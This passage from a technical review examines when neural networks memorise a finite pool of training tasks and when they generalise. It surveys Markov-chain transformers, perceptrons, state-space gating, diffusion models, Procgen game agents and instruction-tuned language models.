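To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a small model with only the essential parts of the task recognition head. An encoder turns each pair of states into a vector, the model averages these vectors, and a decoder combines the average with the current state. The model cannot form an induction head. The researchers varied the size of the task vector and the depth of the encoder and decoder. For each version, they searched for the largest pool on which the training loss still fell below that of the generalising predictor.

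Making the encoder deeper hardly changed this limit, but cutting the decoder from two hidden layers to one reduced it to about a tenth. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to about 100 numbers. Recognising a chain is therefore fairly easy, and the hard part is representing many chains in one vector and retrieving the right probabilities for each.

The model supports a capacity limit, but it does not confirm the figure of 7,000. Its standard decoder has two hidden layers, while the perceptrons of the full transformer have one. Each run also stopped after 400,000 steps, so a deeper decoder's advantage could come partly from learning faster rather than storing more.

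The small model also generalised when the pool was very large and the task vector had at least about 100 numbers. A vector of that size can hold the frequency of every possible pair of ten states, so the decoder can read off the transition probabilities of a chain it has never seen. With few chains, the model memorised even when the vector was this large. Gibson and colleagues found similar behaviour in the full transformer after forcing its second attention layer to average over the whole sequence, which rules out an induction head. The network could still generalise from pair frequencies once its vectors had about 100 numbers.

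A task vector is therefore not in itself a sign of memorising. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues found such vectors in language models in 2023, though according to *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025), later work has shown that they often fail to appear. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with heads that compute task vectors in 12 language models. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the task-vector heads, many of which had been induction heads earlier in training. Since a network can use task vectors either to generalise or to memorise, this change does not show that language models end up looking up stored tasks, even though its order resembles that of a Markov-chain network that generalises first and memorises later.

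### How speed and capacity fit together

With two thresholds, speed and capacity can both be right, for different pool sizes:

| Chains in the pool | Learned first | After very long training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorising | Memorising |
| From about 94 to several thousand | Generalising | Memorising |
| More than several thousand | Generalising | Generalising (predicted) |

Between K₁* and K₂*, whether a network appears to memorise or generalise depends on when training stops. In short runs, the apparent threshold is near K₁*, which is set by speed. With longer training, networks switch to memorising on more of the pools, so the apparent threshold moves towards K₂*. Park and colleagues saw such a shift. The threshold in one-layer transformers corresponds to K₁*, because those networks could still store their pools.

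The regression threshold found by Raventós and colleagues is hard to classify as either a speed threshold or a capacity threshold. It did not move with longer training, which suggests a capacity limit, but it also did not move with longer vectors in the base network, which suggests that capacity is not the limit. The evidence for two thresholds is therefore good only for Markov chains.

Yan and colleagues argue that capacity did not cause the change to generalising in their own networks. Their rarer tasks shared a fixed part of the data, so adding more of these tasks left fewer training sequences for each. When they kept the number of sequences per task constant, the change disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network up to 16 times as wide only delayed the change. This is strong evidence that the amount of data per task set their threshold, although there could still be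 a capacity limit at larger pools, which their tests may not have reached. It also raises a question about the estimates of K₂*, because with a fixed number of sequences per step, a larger pool also means less data for each chain.

### Permanent or only very slow?

In Turnbull and Simon's kernel account, a model generalises only temporarily before it memorises, whereas Gibson and colleagues predict that it generalises permanently above K₂*.

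Unlike a kernel, a network with a fixed number of weights can't store unlimited random chains exactly, so perfect memorising must have a limit. The remaining disagreement is about whether the network can still gain anything from its particular pool once the pool exceeds that limit. Turnbull and Simon's account suggests that it can, because a network can learn general features of a pool without storing any single task. In regression with 8 dimensions, for example, 120 numbers describe the skewness of a pool, however many tasks it holds. A network too small to store the tasks can easily store those numbers, though they become less useful as the pool grows.

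A network can keep generalising to the end of a long run even when the number of tasks is not above its capacity. Turnbull and Simon's transformer did so with 256 carefully arranged tasks, but not with 256 random ones.

Longer runs near the estimated threshold would be the most direct test. If K₂* is 7,000, doubling the pool from 1,750 to 3,500 chains should make the generalising stage about 2.25 times as long, while doubling it from 3,400 to 6,800 should make the stage more than 300 times as long. If the stage's length instead follows a power law in pool size, both doublings should multiply it by the same factor. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, too, there is no pool size at which the length suddenly becomes infinite while memorising still has the lower loss. The test should also keep the number of sequences per chain constant, to distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of data.

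The prediction would be refuted if a network memorised a pool of 10,000 chains, but a failure to memorise them might only mean that the network needed more training time. A better test of capacity would give the second perceptron a fixed random vector for each chain, so that the network would not have to recognise the chain. If the network still could not beat the generalising predictor on its training chains, but could with a deeper second perceptron, the limit would be in storage and retrieval.

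The measure of memorising also matters. Gibson and colleagues dated memorisation to the point when the training loss fell below that of the best possible generalising predictor. A network that generalises slightly imperfectly could have learned something about its pool well before that point. Comparing its loss on training chains with its loss on a large number of new chains would reveal smaller gains. If generalising is strictly permanent, the gap between the two losses should stay at zero above K₂*. If Turnbull and Simon are right, the gap should grow slowly, and should appear sooner for a pool whose statistics differ more from those of the full distribution, even when the number of tasks is the same.

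## Multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks and state-space models

Kernels and random-feature networks have no attention, yet they also generalise to new regression tasks before they memorise their pool. Their features are fixed, however, so these results don't show how networks without attention behave when they learn their own features. Researchers have tried many such networks on in-context tasks, but only some of these experiments varied K. In the others, every training sequence came with a new task. Success in those experiments shows that a network can learn a general method, but not whether it would memorise a small pool or how many tasks it would need before it stopped memorising.

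### Perceptrons that read the whole context

The multilayer perceptron that Kirsch and colleagues trained on scrambled images never solved a new task, but it received only one image at a time. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, gave perceptrons the whole context by joining all the examples and the query into one vector, which has 81 entries for eight examples in eight dimensions. They trained the network to output the answer to the query.

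They compared these perceptrons with transformers and with MLP-Mixers, which also have no attention. Each Mixer layer combines the numbers within each position, then combines the positions with one another. The weights for combining positions are the same for every input, whereas attention computes them from each context.

For regression, Tong and Pehlevan used 8 dimensions, 8 examples and a noise variance of 0.05, and trained each kind of network on pools of different sizes. With few tasks, the errors of all three kinds followed those of the memorising predictor, both on the pool and on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the errors quickly changed to match those of ridge regression. Tong and Pehlevan compared average errors, which is a looser test than the answer-by-answer comparison of Raventós and colleagues. Still, a network is unlikely to match one optimal predictor on both pool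 and new tasks with a small pool, and the other with a large one, without changing its method.

The classification experiments followed Reddy's design of K labelled Gaussian clusters, and the training context always included the query's cluster. The researchers tested in-context learning with either new clusters or familiar clusters whose labels had been swapped, and the results were almost identical. Again, as K increased, all three kinds of network shifted from using memorised labels to using the labels in the context.

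The change from memorising to generalising therefore requires neither attention nor a network that treats the examples as a sequence, since it also occurs in multilayer perceptrons, which receive the examples as a single list of numbers.

### How many tasks, and how much training

In regression, the transformer changed at a somewhat smaller K than the perceptron and the Mixer. In classification, the transformer and the Mixer both changed at a somewhat smaller K than the perceptron. These differences are small compared with those among transformers, whose regression thresholds varied about a hundredfold between studies.

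Tong and Pehlevan compared networks at equal compute, meaning the same number of arithmetic operations during training, but the amount of training data could differ. In regression, their longest perceptron runs had about 2 million steps, compared with 600,000 for transformers and 500,000 for Mixers, all with 128 sequences per step. In classification, perceptrons trained for at most 128,000 steps, transformers for 16,000 and Mixers for 24,000. Longer training raised the threshold for Markov chains, so some of the difference in K may be due to training length rather than architecture.

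No architecture consistently needed less compute than the others. With enough compute and an unlimited supply of tasks, all three came close to ridge regression, though transformers did somewhat better on small compute budgets. In classification with 2,048 clusters, perceptrons had the lower loss on small budgets. They also needed less compute than transformers to pick the point nearest to a query from five points on a circle, or to find the odd one out among six points. The sequences in these last two tasks always contained new points, so the results don't show the effect of K.

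All these comparisons use an unlimited supply of fresh sequences. Tong and Pehlevan expect transformers to do better when data is scarce, because attention already has some of the structure that a perceptron must learn.

In one of their perceptron experiments, the network saw two symbols and had to decide whether they were the same. It trained on half of the symbols and was tested on the other half. With more than about 512 symbols in total, it did much better than chance on the unseen half, and with more than about 4,096 it was almost perfect. The experiment varied the number of symbols rather than the number of tasks, but the network similarly stopped depending on the particular items from training.

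Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved in 2023 that perceptrons cannot learn this rule for unseen symbols. In their proof, each symbol has its own input, so a new symbol activates weights that training has never adjusted. Tong and Pehlevan avoided the problem by turning each symbol into a random vector, so that a new symbol uses the same inputs as the familiar ones.

### Long contexts and repeated clusters

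In regression with an unlimited supply of tasks, the error of perceptrons rose quickly as contexts became longer, and beyond 26 examples they did not learn in context at all. Mixers stayed at the optimum even with very long contexts, and transformers stayed near it, though less reliably. This is probably because a perceptron has separate input weights for every position, so it has to learn how to use an example separately at each position. Mixers and transformers reuse weights across positions.

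In classification, the perceptron's loss hardly changed as contexts grew longer, while the Mixer's rose slightly. The contexts contained only two different labels, which may have kept the task manageable for a perceptron.

All the networks relied more on the context when it contained more items from each cluster, as in the experiments of Chan and colleagues and of Reddy. Transformers shifted to relying on the context with fewer items from each cluster and fewer clusters than the other two networks needed.

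A very large supply of tasks did not always make in-context learning easier. When Tong and Pehlevan drew new clusters for every sequence, all three networks could still learn with eight items in the context. With 16 or more, all three, including the transformer, only guessed between the two labels in the context. With a large but fixed set of clusters, networks could learn the full method at this length, even though they could also have stored the labels. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that the fixed clusters work like a curriculum, with an easier problem preparing the network for a harder one. Kirsch and colleagues had seen something similar when an easy subtask removed the long plateau in training.

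This makes unlimited tasks harder to use as a test of architectures, because a network that fails on them may lack a suitable starting point rather than the ability to learn in context.

### Thirteen architectures and a choice of methods

In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) compared thirteen architectures: two transformers, three recurrent networks, two convolutional networks and six newer designs, including Mamba, a state-space model. Recurrent networks read one position at a time and carry a fixed-size summary, the state, from each position to the next. State-space models also carry a state, but they update it in a way that lets training process many positions at once. Convolutional networks combine each position with others in a limited window.

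In one set of experiments, every sequence contained a new task: a regression vector, a set of clusters, or a list of symbol pairs in which the network had to look up a given symbol's partner. All thirteen architectures learned the easiest version of each kind of task. On the hardest regression task, the two transformers matched ridge regression after 31 examples, as did Mamba and RetNet (a relative of linear attention). Some recurrent networks were also competitive, but only with a few combinations of settings. The transformers and four of the state-space designs lost the most accuracy when contexts were much longer than those in training.

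Lee and colleagues also repeated Chan and colleagues' experiments with handwritten characters, in which a network can either recall a label from training or copy it from the context. They varied the share of bursty sequences, whose contexts contain the query's class, but not the number of classes.

| Share of bursty sequences | Architectures that typically learned from the context |
|---|---|
| None | None |
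| 50% | Llama 2, Hyena |
| 90% or more | Llama 2, Hyena, GPT-2, Mamba, H3, RWKV |

RetNet, the state-space model S4, both convolutional networks and all three recurrent networks tended to memorise even when every sequence was bursty. Every run reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training data, so this was not a failure to train. RetNet was among the best at regression with unlimited tasks, but it learned to use the context in only 2 of 108 runs when memorising was possible. A network's in-context performance when it cannot memorise is therefore a poor guide to whether it will learn in context when it can.

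The two transformers also differed. When half of the sequences were bursty, Llama 2 relied on the context and GPT-2 did not, so attention alone does not determine whether a network relies on the context. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each network encodes position.

Chan and colleagues reported that recurrent networks never learned in context on this task. They used 1,600 classes and 90% bursty sequences, gave the recurrent networks the same depth and number of weights as the transformer, and searched widely for good settings. Lee and colleagues found that every architecture except one of the convolutional networks learned in context in its best run, and that the GRU, a type of recurrent network, did so even when only half of the sequences were bursty. These runs were rare, so both studies suggest that recurrent networks typically fail to learn in context on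 this task, though they differ on whether it is possible.

Neither study tested whether more classes would have made the recurrent networks rely more on the context, as happened with transformers. That simple experiment would show whether these networks have a threshold at a higher K or none at any K that is practical to test.

### What a fixed-size state has to hold

A transformer can look back at every position in the context, but a recurrent network has only its state. Whether that is a handicap depends on the task. Ridge regression needs only the sums XᵀX and Xᵀy, which a network can update after each example. In 8 dimensions these sums contain 44 different numbers, however long the context is. The memorising predictor can use the same numbers, because they determine how well each stored task fits compared with the others. A small state therefore does not rule out either predictor. Gibson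 and colleagues found that the circuit a transformer uses to recognise a stored Markov chain averages a vector over the sequence. A recurrent network could also keep such an average in its state as it reads.

Copying the label of one particular item, by contrast, requires a state that grows with the context. The network has to keep every item until the query arrives, because the query could repeat any of them.

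Kirsch and colleagues trained several architectures with states of different sizes on their scrambled-image tasks. State size predicted performance on new tasks better than the number of weights did. Networks with states of the same size performed about equally well, even when they had very different numbers of weights. With 100 examples, the transformer had a state of well over 10,000 numbers. An LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer, had a hidden state of 256 numbers in their main comparison. After 99 labelled examples from Fashion-MNIST, the LSTM classified the next image correctly 28% of the time, less than half as often as the transformer.

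The LSTM had trained on a pool of 2²⁵ (about 34 million) tasks, far more than a transformer had needed. Evidently, a large K is not enough if the network can't store the contents of the context. Kirsch and colleagues also found LSTMs with larger states harder to train, so their result may reflect limited memory, difficulties in training, or both.

Limited memory is unlikely to explain the failures on handwritten characters, because the context holds only eight labelled items. Something in the training must have favoured recall in that case.

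### Gates that favour memorising

In *On the Importance of Gating*, Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) propose that a strong gate may lead a state-space model to learn to recall answers before it learns to look them up in the context. These models usually have a gate that shrinks the old state a little at every step, so earlier positions fade. When the gate is strong, this weakens the signal from the context.

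They analysed a one-layer model on K fixed items, each with a permanent label of +1 or −1. In every context, each label is flipped with probability ε, and the correct answer is the label shown in the context. Recall is therefore right with probability 1 − ε, and only looking up the label is always right. Let α be the fraction of the matching example's signal that is left when the query arrives. At the start of training,

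growth of looking up / growth of recall = K·α² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²)

K appears in this ratio because every sequence trains the weight for looking up labels in the context, while a stored label improves only when its own item is the query, which happens once in K sequences. Setting the ratio to 1 gives the number of items above which looking up labels grows faster than storing them. For ε = 0.1, this threshold is about 7 items if half of the signal is left, 97 if a tenth is left and 8,200 if a hundredth is left. Here the architecture shifts the threshold by changing the speed of learning, much as in the race between recall and copying that Nguyen and Reddy described in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*.

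The formula describes only the first moments of training, and it assumes that the items hardly overlap, which requires many more dimensions than items. In the longer run, the model always learns to look up, because recall cannot answer every query. The waiting time is proportional to

1 / (α₀ · log(1/α₀))

where α₀ is the value of α at the start. If α₀ falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the wait becomes five times as long. Memorising comes first and generalising later, the reverse of the order in transience, where stored tasks give the lowest loss.

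Experiments with the small model confirmed the effect of the starting gate and the waiting time. Tong and colleagues then trained a 24-layer Mamba-2 network on a fixed dictionary of 10,000 key-value pairs, with up to 512 pairs in each context. Keys and values had eight tokens each, and each token of a value had a 10% chance of being changed, so perfect recall of the dictionary reproduced a whole value 43% of the time. With its usual starting gate, the network was still at 43% after 100,000 steps. With a much weaker starting gate, it learned to look up the values in the context perfectly. The queries always concerned pairs from the beginning of the context, which fade the most, so the usual gate would probably do less harm elsewhere.

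These experiments varied the gate and kept the number of items fixed. There is good evidence for the role of the gate, but the predicted role of K has only been calculated. Repeating the dictionary experiment with 1,000 and 100,000 pairs would test that prediction directly.

Networks with stronger gates did better than those with weaker gates when the queries concerned recent pairs and contexts grew to as many as 2,048 pairs, because fading also removes irrelevant items.

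*Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) identifies the gate as a main reason for Mamba's success on nonlinear regression tasks. In the paper's experiments, Mamba appeared to need less training data than transformers.

Tong and colleagues also saw the effect of the gate in a language model. They weakened or strengthened the gate of a Mamba model with 1.5 billion weights, already trained on ordinary text, then trained it further to call software functions from a list in the prompt. With a weaker gate, the model chose the right function somewhat more often and less often called a function that was not on the list.

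### Tasks of different kinds

All the tasks in a regression pool have the same form, so K can increase without adding any new kind of problem. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) proves that Mamba generalises to unseen tasks if the training tasks evenly cover all the patterns and labels that occur in the unseen ones. A large pool makes this coverage likely but does not guarantee it.

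In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and a perceptron-based network on 1 to 16 kinds of operation on whole numbers, such as addition, multiplication and reversing digits. They measured how well a linear formula could predict the answers to untrained tasks from the networks' internal vectors, but did not test in-context learning. For transformers, the share of variation that the formula explained rose from 20% with one training task to 37% with 16. The perceptron-based network showed no such trend, but it had one block of layers and the transformer had four, so depth could account for the difference.

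In a second test, Meng and colleagues trained the networks further on 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one. A transformer that had first learned eight tasks then got 72% of answers right, while one that had learned four got almost none. The eight tasks included finding the next number, and without that task the score fell to 17%. A transformer that had learned all 16 tasks scored 21%. This was partly because each task received less training, but doubling the training raised the score only to 36%.

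## Image generators and game-playing agents

In the experiments so far, K counted the rules that a network had to infer or recall. Researchers have seen similar changes from memorising to generalising when they varied the number of training images for an image generator or the number of levels on which a program learned to play a video game. Image generators are more like regression than game-playing programs are, because the best solution for a finite training set has almost the same formula in both cases.

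### Why a perfect image generator would copy

Many image generators use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, the network receives images with random noise added and estimates the originals. To generate a new image, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time.

The squared error is lowest if the network outputs the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, weighted by their probability. For a noisy image y, noise variance σ² per pixel and K training images x₁ to x_K, this average is

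p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_K x_K, with p_k proportional to exp(−‖y − x_k‖² / 2σ²)

This is the memorising predictor with images in place of tasks. The noisy image serves as the context, and K is the number of distinct images.

For example, suppose each image is a single pixel and the training set has two images, with brightness +1 and −1. If the noise variance is 0.25 and the noisy pixel has brightness 0.3, the best estimate is 0.83, the same as for the pool of two slopes after one reading of 0.3. If the noise variance falls to 0.01, the estimate becomes 1.00. Very little noise is left in the last steps of generation, so the nearest training image gets almost all the weight, and the result is a copy of it.

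Turnbull and Simon point out that the same paradox appears in regression. In theory, preventing copying requires a training set that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but in practice far fewer images are enough.

### Two networks that generate the same face

Nobody has a formula for the best denoiser for all possible photographs, so researchers can't measure a network's distance to the generalising predictor as they do in regression. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) instead trained two networks on sets of faces with no image in common, then had each generate an image from the same starting noise. The two results should agree if both networks have learned what faces in general look like, and differ if they only store their training images.

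Each network had 7.6 million weights and trained on a set of between 1 and 100,000 faces from the CelebA collection, at 80 × 80 pixels. It went through its training set 1,000 times.

| Faces in each training set | Generated images |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Nearly identical to a training image |
| 1,000 | Similar to a training image, with distorted regions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical for both networks, and unlike their training images |

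To measure this, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the two networks' outputs, and between each output and its closest training image. This similarity is 1 when two images differ at most in overall brightness. As the training sets grew, the two networks' outputs became more similar to each other and less similar to their closest training images. The error on training images also rose while the error on new images fell, until the two were equal at every noise level with 100,000 faces. Pictures of bedrooms and a smaller type of network gave similar results.

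If two networks produce the same output, it no longer depends on which images they trained on, but it could still be wrong. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore also trained networks on artificial images for which the researchers roughly knew the best possible denoiser. The networks came close to it for images made of smooth regions with smooth edges. They fell short for pictures of discs that varied in only five properties, and did much worse on faces whose pixels had been shuffled, with the same shuffle applied to every image.

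These failures help to explain why incomplete memorisation is useful for photographs. The networks favour patterns that follow an image's outlines and smooth areas. Photographs contain many such patterns, so what a network learns without storing individual images describes photographs in general well.

### An early time and a late time

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied how the change from memorisation to generalisation depends on training time. They trained networks with 4 million weights on 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 × 32 pixels. At different points in training, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images. They counted a generated image as memorised if it was at least three times closer to one training image than to any other.

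The networks began to generate good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. They began to copy training images after about 300 × K steps, where K is the number of training images. This is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and 2.5 million for 8,192. By these figures, the two times coincide at about 330 faces. With larger sets, the networks generate good new images for a period before they start copying, and this period gets longer as K grows.

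Each step used 512 images, so for any set of at least 512, copying began when each image had appeared about 150,000 times. To test whether repetition alone caused the copying, Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the whole set at every step, which showed each image once per step whatever the set's size, K. The time until copying still grew in proportion to K, so each image in a larger set had to be repeated more times before copying began.

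They explain the two times with a random-feature model. The best denoiser for a finite training set has a smooth part, which is close to the best denoiser for the full distribution, and an irregular part, which depends on the individual training images. The model learns the smooth part first and takes time proportional to K to learn the irregular part. Turnbull and Simon's account of regression has the same structure.

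When there are more images than random features, the model cannot store them all, and it generalises however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues expect a similar limit for their image networks. These networks would then have speed and capacity thresholds like those for Markov chains, though the evidence for the upper limit is indirect in both cases. The time until memorisation grew in proportion to K for images, but Gibson and colleagues found that it rose much more steeply for Markov chains.

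The effect of network size may also reflect training speed rather than capacity. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that larger networks start to generalise at a larger K on photographs of objects and churches, and attributes this to their greater capacity. Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling a network's width halves both the time it takes to produce good images and the time it takes to start copying. A wider network could therefore copy more images after the same number of steps simply because it learns faster. The K at which the two times coincide hardly changed between 1 million and 16 million weights.

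A fixed training budget can also make the change look sharper or shift the K at which it appears. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), the share of new images rose from 34% to 100% when the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 cosmological images, and from 17% to 84% for a larger network. The paper notes that smaller sets were repeated many more times during training, so where the change appears depends partly on the budget.

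*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that it is hard to find a set-up in which a network first generates good images and later memorises its training data, all within a practical training time. The paper conjectures that most datasets used in practice are so large that training always stops before memorisation begins. With a million images, for instance, Bonnaire and colleagues' network would need about 300 million steps to reach that point.

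*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on training time. It relates the change to how hard it is to guess which training image lies behind a noisy one. More noise, more training images and a more limited view of the noisy image all make the guess harder and favour generalising.

### Are images tasks?

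The formulas treat an image as a task, but an image is a single example, not a rule that generates examples. A diffusion model that has memorised its training images can restore them from new noisy versions, but adding noise does not create a new image. This memorisation is therefore closer to storing a text word for word than to storing a task, and an ordinary test on unseen images reveals it.

The generalising solutions also differ. Ridge regression infers a new rule from several examples of it, while a denoiser only has to recover one image from a damaged version. The image experiments are good evidence that a network can fail to reach a memorising optimum and learn something useful instead, and that more distinct training items delay memorising, but they provide little evidence about how networks learn to infer tasks from a context.

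### Storing data points or features

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) shows what can replace stored examples in a much smaller network. The network is an autoencoder, which is trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, of which about ten are not zero. The network compresses this list to two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. K is the number of training inputs.

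With few inputs, the network places their points at the corners of a regular polygon, one corner for each input, while the directions that represent single features look disordered. With many inputs, the points look disordered and the feature directions form a regular shape. Five features make a pentagon, and the network largely ignores the other 9,995. It has switched from representing whole data points to representing features that many data points share.

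A wide range separates these two states. Within it, neither picture is clear, and the error on new inputs rises before it falls. In the original experiment, the range was from about 700 to 5,000 inputs. When Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment, he found the same stages, but the range was from about 100 to 20,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference.

Jermyn also tested two explanations for the threshold at which features take over. The first was that the network can hold only a limited number of data points. Holding more points requires larger weights, so stronger weight decay should lower the threshold, but changing the weight decay had no effect. The second was that each feature has to occur often enough, in different combinations, for the network to tell it apart from the others. When Jermyn varied how rare the features were, the change consistently came when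 each had occurred about ten times, though the match was less exact for networks that compress to more than two numbers.

A single network can also represent both individual inputs and features. Jermyn trained one on 30,000 inputs and included one of them five times. The repeated input took one place in the pentagon, and features took the other four. This resembles the transformers that stored common classes and learned rare ones from the context, though Jermyn's network has no context to learn from. Henighan and colleagues call their theory of memorisation naive and leave open whether it applies to real models.

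### Seen and unseen game levels

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For a long time, researchers commonly tested agents on the same games and levels used in training, so a high score could come from memorising. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to separate memorisation from generalisation. The agent has to cross a level full of obstacles to reach a coin at the far end. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. Here K is the number of training levels.

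They trained each agent for 256 million time steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. The table gives the percentage of levels that agents solved with a network of three convolutional layers and with a deeper network.

| Training levels | 3 layers, seen | 3 layers, unseen | Deeper, seen | Deeper, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
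| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The performance gap between seen and unseen levels shrinks gradually as the number of training levels grows. For the deeper network, the gap is below one percentage point from 8,000 levels onward, but for the shallower one it is still 1.7 points at 16,000. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, the agent needed between 64,000 and 128,000 training levels to close the gap.

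Generalisation depends on the training method as well as the number of levels. With 500 CoinRun levels, weight decay and altered images both reduced the gap between training and test performance, and random changes to the agent's actions helped even more.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to the 16 Procgen games, with 100 to 100,000 training levels each. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on unseen levels as on training levels. After training on 500 levels, larger networks did better on unseen ones, whereas larger diffusion models and many of the larger regression networks needed more training items before they generalised.

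A second Procgen experiment gives better evidence of what the agent has stored, which a low score on unseen levels does not show. The agents always played the same levels in the same order, and in most games they became good at the first several. Putting the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game.

A small gap can be misleading too, because an agent that has learned nothing plays equally badly everywhere. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends comparing the scores on training and unseen levels with those of a player that presses buttons at random. In the game Heist, agents trained on 200 levels scored 2.88 on unseen levels, no better than the random player's 3.15. Longer training raised their score on the training levels but not on unseen ones.

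How the agent chooses its actions also affects the result. In the game Miner, agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they drew each action from the network's probabilities, and 0.60 when they always took the most probable one. The random player scored 1.17, so the same network can score much better or worse than chance.

### Are levels tasks?

Levels of a game share their controls, physics and goal, and often most of their obstacles, so agents trained on only 100 CoinRun levels could already solve two thirds of the unseen ones. In regression, a new random vector w shares only its distribution with the stored ones. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between training on more attempts, on more tasks under the same rules, and on environments with new rules. In this classification, a new level is at most a new task with the same rules.

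Memorising also helps less in CoinRun than in regression. The agent sees its surroundings on the screen, so it can play well without knowing which level it is in. The deeper network did almost as well on training levels when it had an unlimited supply of them as when it had 100.

In some games, a larger set of levels even raised the score on the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, this score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that large sets contain enough easy levels for agents to learn skills that help with the hard ones. In the regression experiments, by contrast, the error on the pool kept rising with K.

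Environments are closer to tasks when their rules differ and the agent has to discover them. *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies world models, which are networks that predict what an agent will observe after each action. The environments include randomly generated mazes and pole-balancing carts with different physical properties. A world model can use its context, a record of L earlier observations and actions, either to recognise a stored environment or to learn how a new one behaves. These two strategies resemble the memorising and generalising predictors.

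They derive an upper limit on the error of each method in a new environment. For recognition it is

α(K − 1) / (3√L) + difference from the best-matching stored environment

where α is a constant and the first term can't exceed the largest difference between two stored environments. For learning, the limit also shrinks as 1/√L, but it depends on the complexity of the environment and not on K. More environments and simpler ones should therefore favour learning, while a longer record helps both methods. On a new environment, recognition keeps the second part of its error however long the record is.

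Wang and colleagues report that their experiments agree with this. The theory offers only limited support, because it compares upper limits on error, which do not show which method has the lower actual error or which one the network will learn. Wang and colleagues also expect longer training to favour recognition, as the network's knowledge of the stored environments improves.

### More environments, but no clear threshold

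*RLVE* (2025) varied the number of training environments in a more practical setting, reinforcement learning for language models. Models trained on more environments did better on 50 unseen ones. More data from the same environments was not enough to produce this improvement, although a single environment can generate unlimited problems. This matches the regression result that K and the total amount of data have separate effects.

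*EnvFactory* (2026) trained language models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments. The models' scores rose with the number of environments, but by less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75. The paper interprets this as diminishing returns, but a smaller gain was to be expected from adding 10 environments than from adding 25.

The kind of variety matters as well. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that a method for improving robot control performed worse than the original controller with one or four training objects, and better with eight. Adding scenes with the same object was less effective overall than adding objects. The paper recommends varying whatever the robot will later face, which fits the finding that regression networks need many tasks spread across many directions.

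None of these results establishes a task-diversity threshold in the sense of the regression experiments, where extra data had opposite effects below and above K*. Neither a score that rises with K nor a gap that closes can show such a reversal. CoinRun could be used to test for one directly, by training agents for different lengths of time on each number of levels and checking whether longer training lowers the score on unseen levels when there are few training levels and raises it when there are many.

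## Language models trained on many kinds of instruction

Unlike regression tasks, tasks in ordinary language can't be clearly counted and have no known optimal predictors. For instance, two sets of news summaries could count as one task or two. Studies of language models can therefore measure only whether training on more tasks improves answers on tasks left out of training.

The earliest large studies used instruction tuning. Researchers take a model already trained on a huge collection of text (pretraining) and train it further on examples of many tasks, each described by a written instruction. The model has less to infer than in regression because the instruction identifies the task.

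### From 62 tasks to 1,836

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on 62 datasets. They sorted the datasets into 12 types, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instructions for each dataset. Before testing a model on one type, they removed every dataset of that type from its instruction tuning, which is stricter than removing only the test dataset.

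"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" reports an experiment that increased the number of types of task used in training from one to seven and measured the average score on three types left out of training. Nearly every addition raised the score, though sentiment analysis added almost nothing, and the score had not levelled off at seven. The types were always added in the same order, starting with those that had the most datasets, so the experiment cannot show whether the gains came from the number of types or from which types were added.

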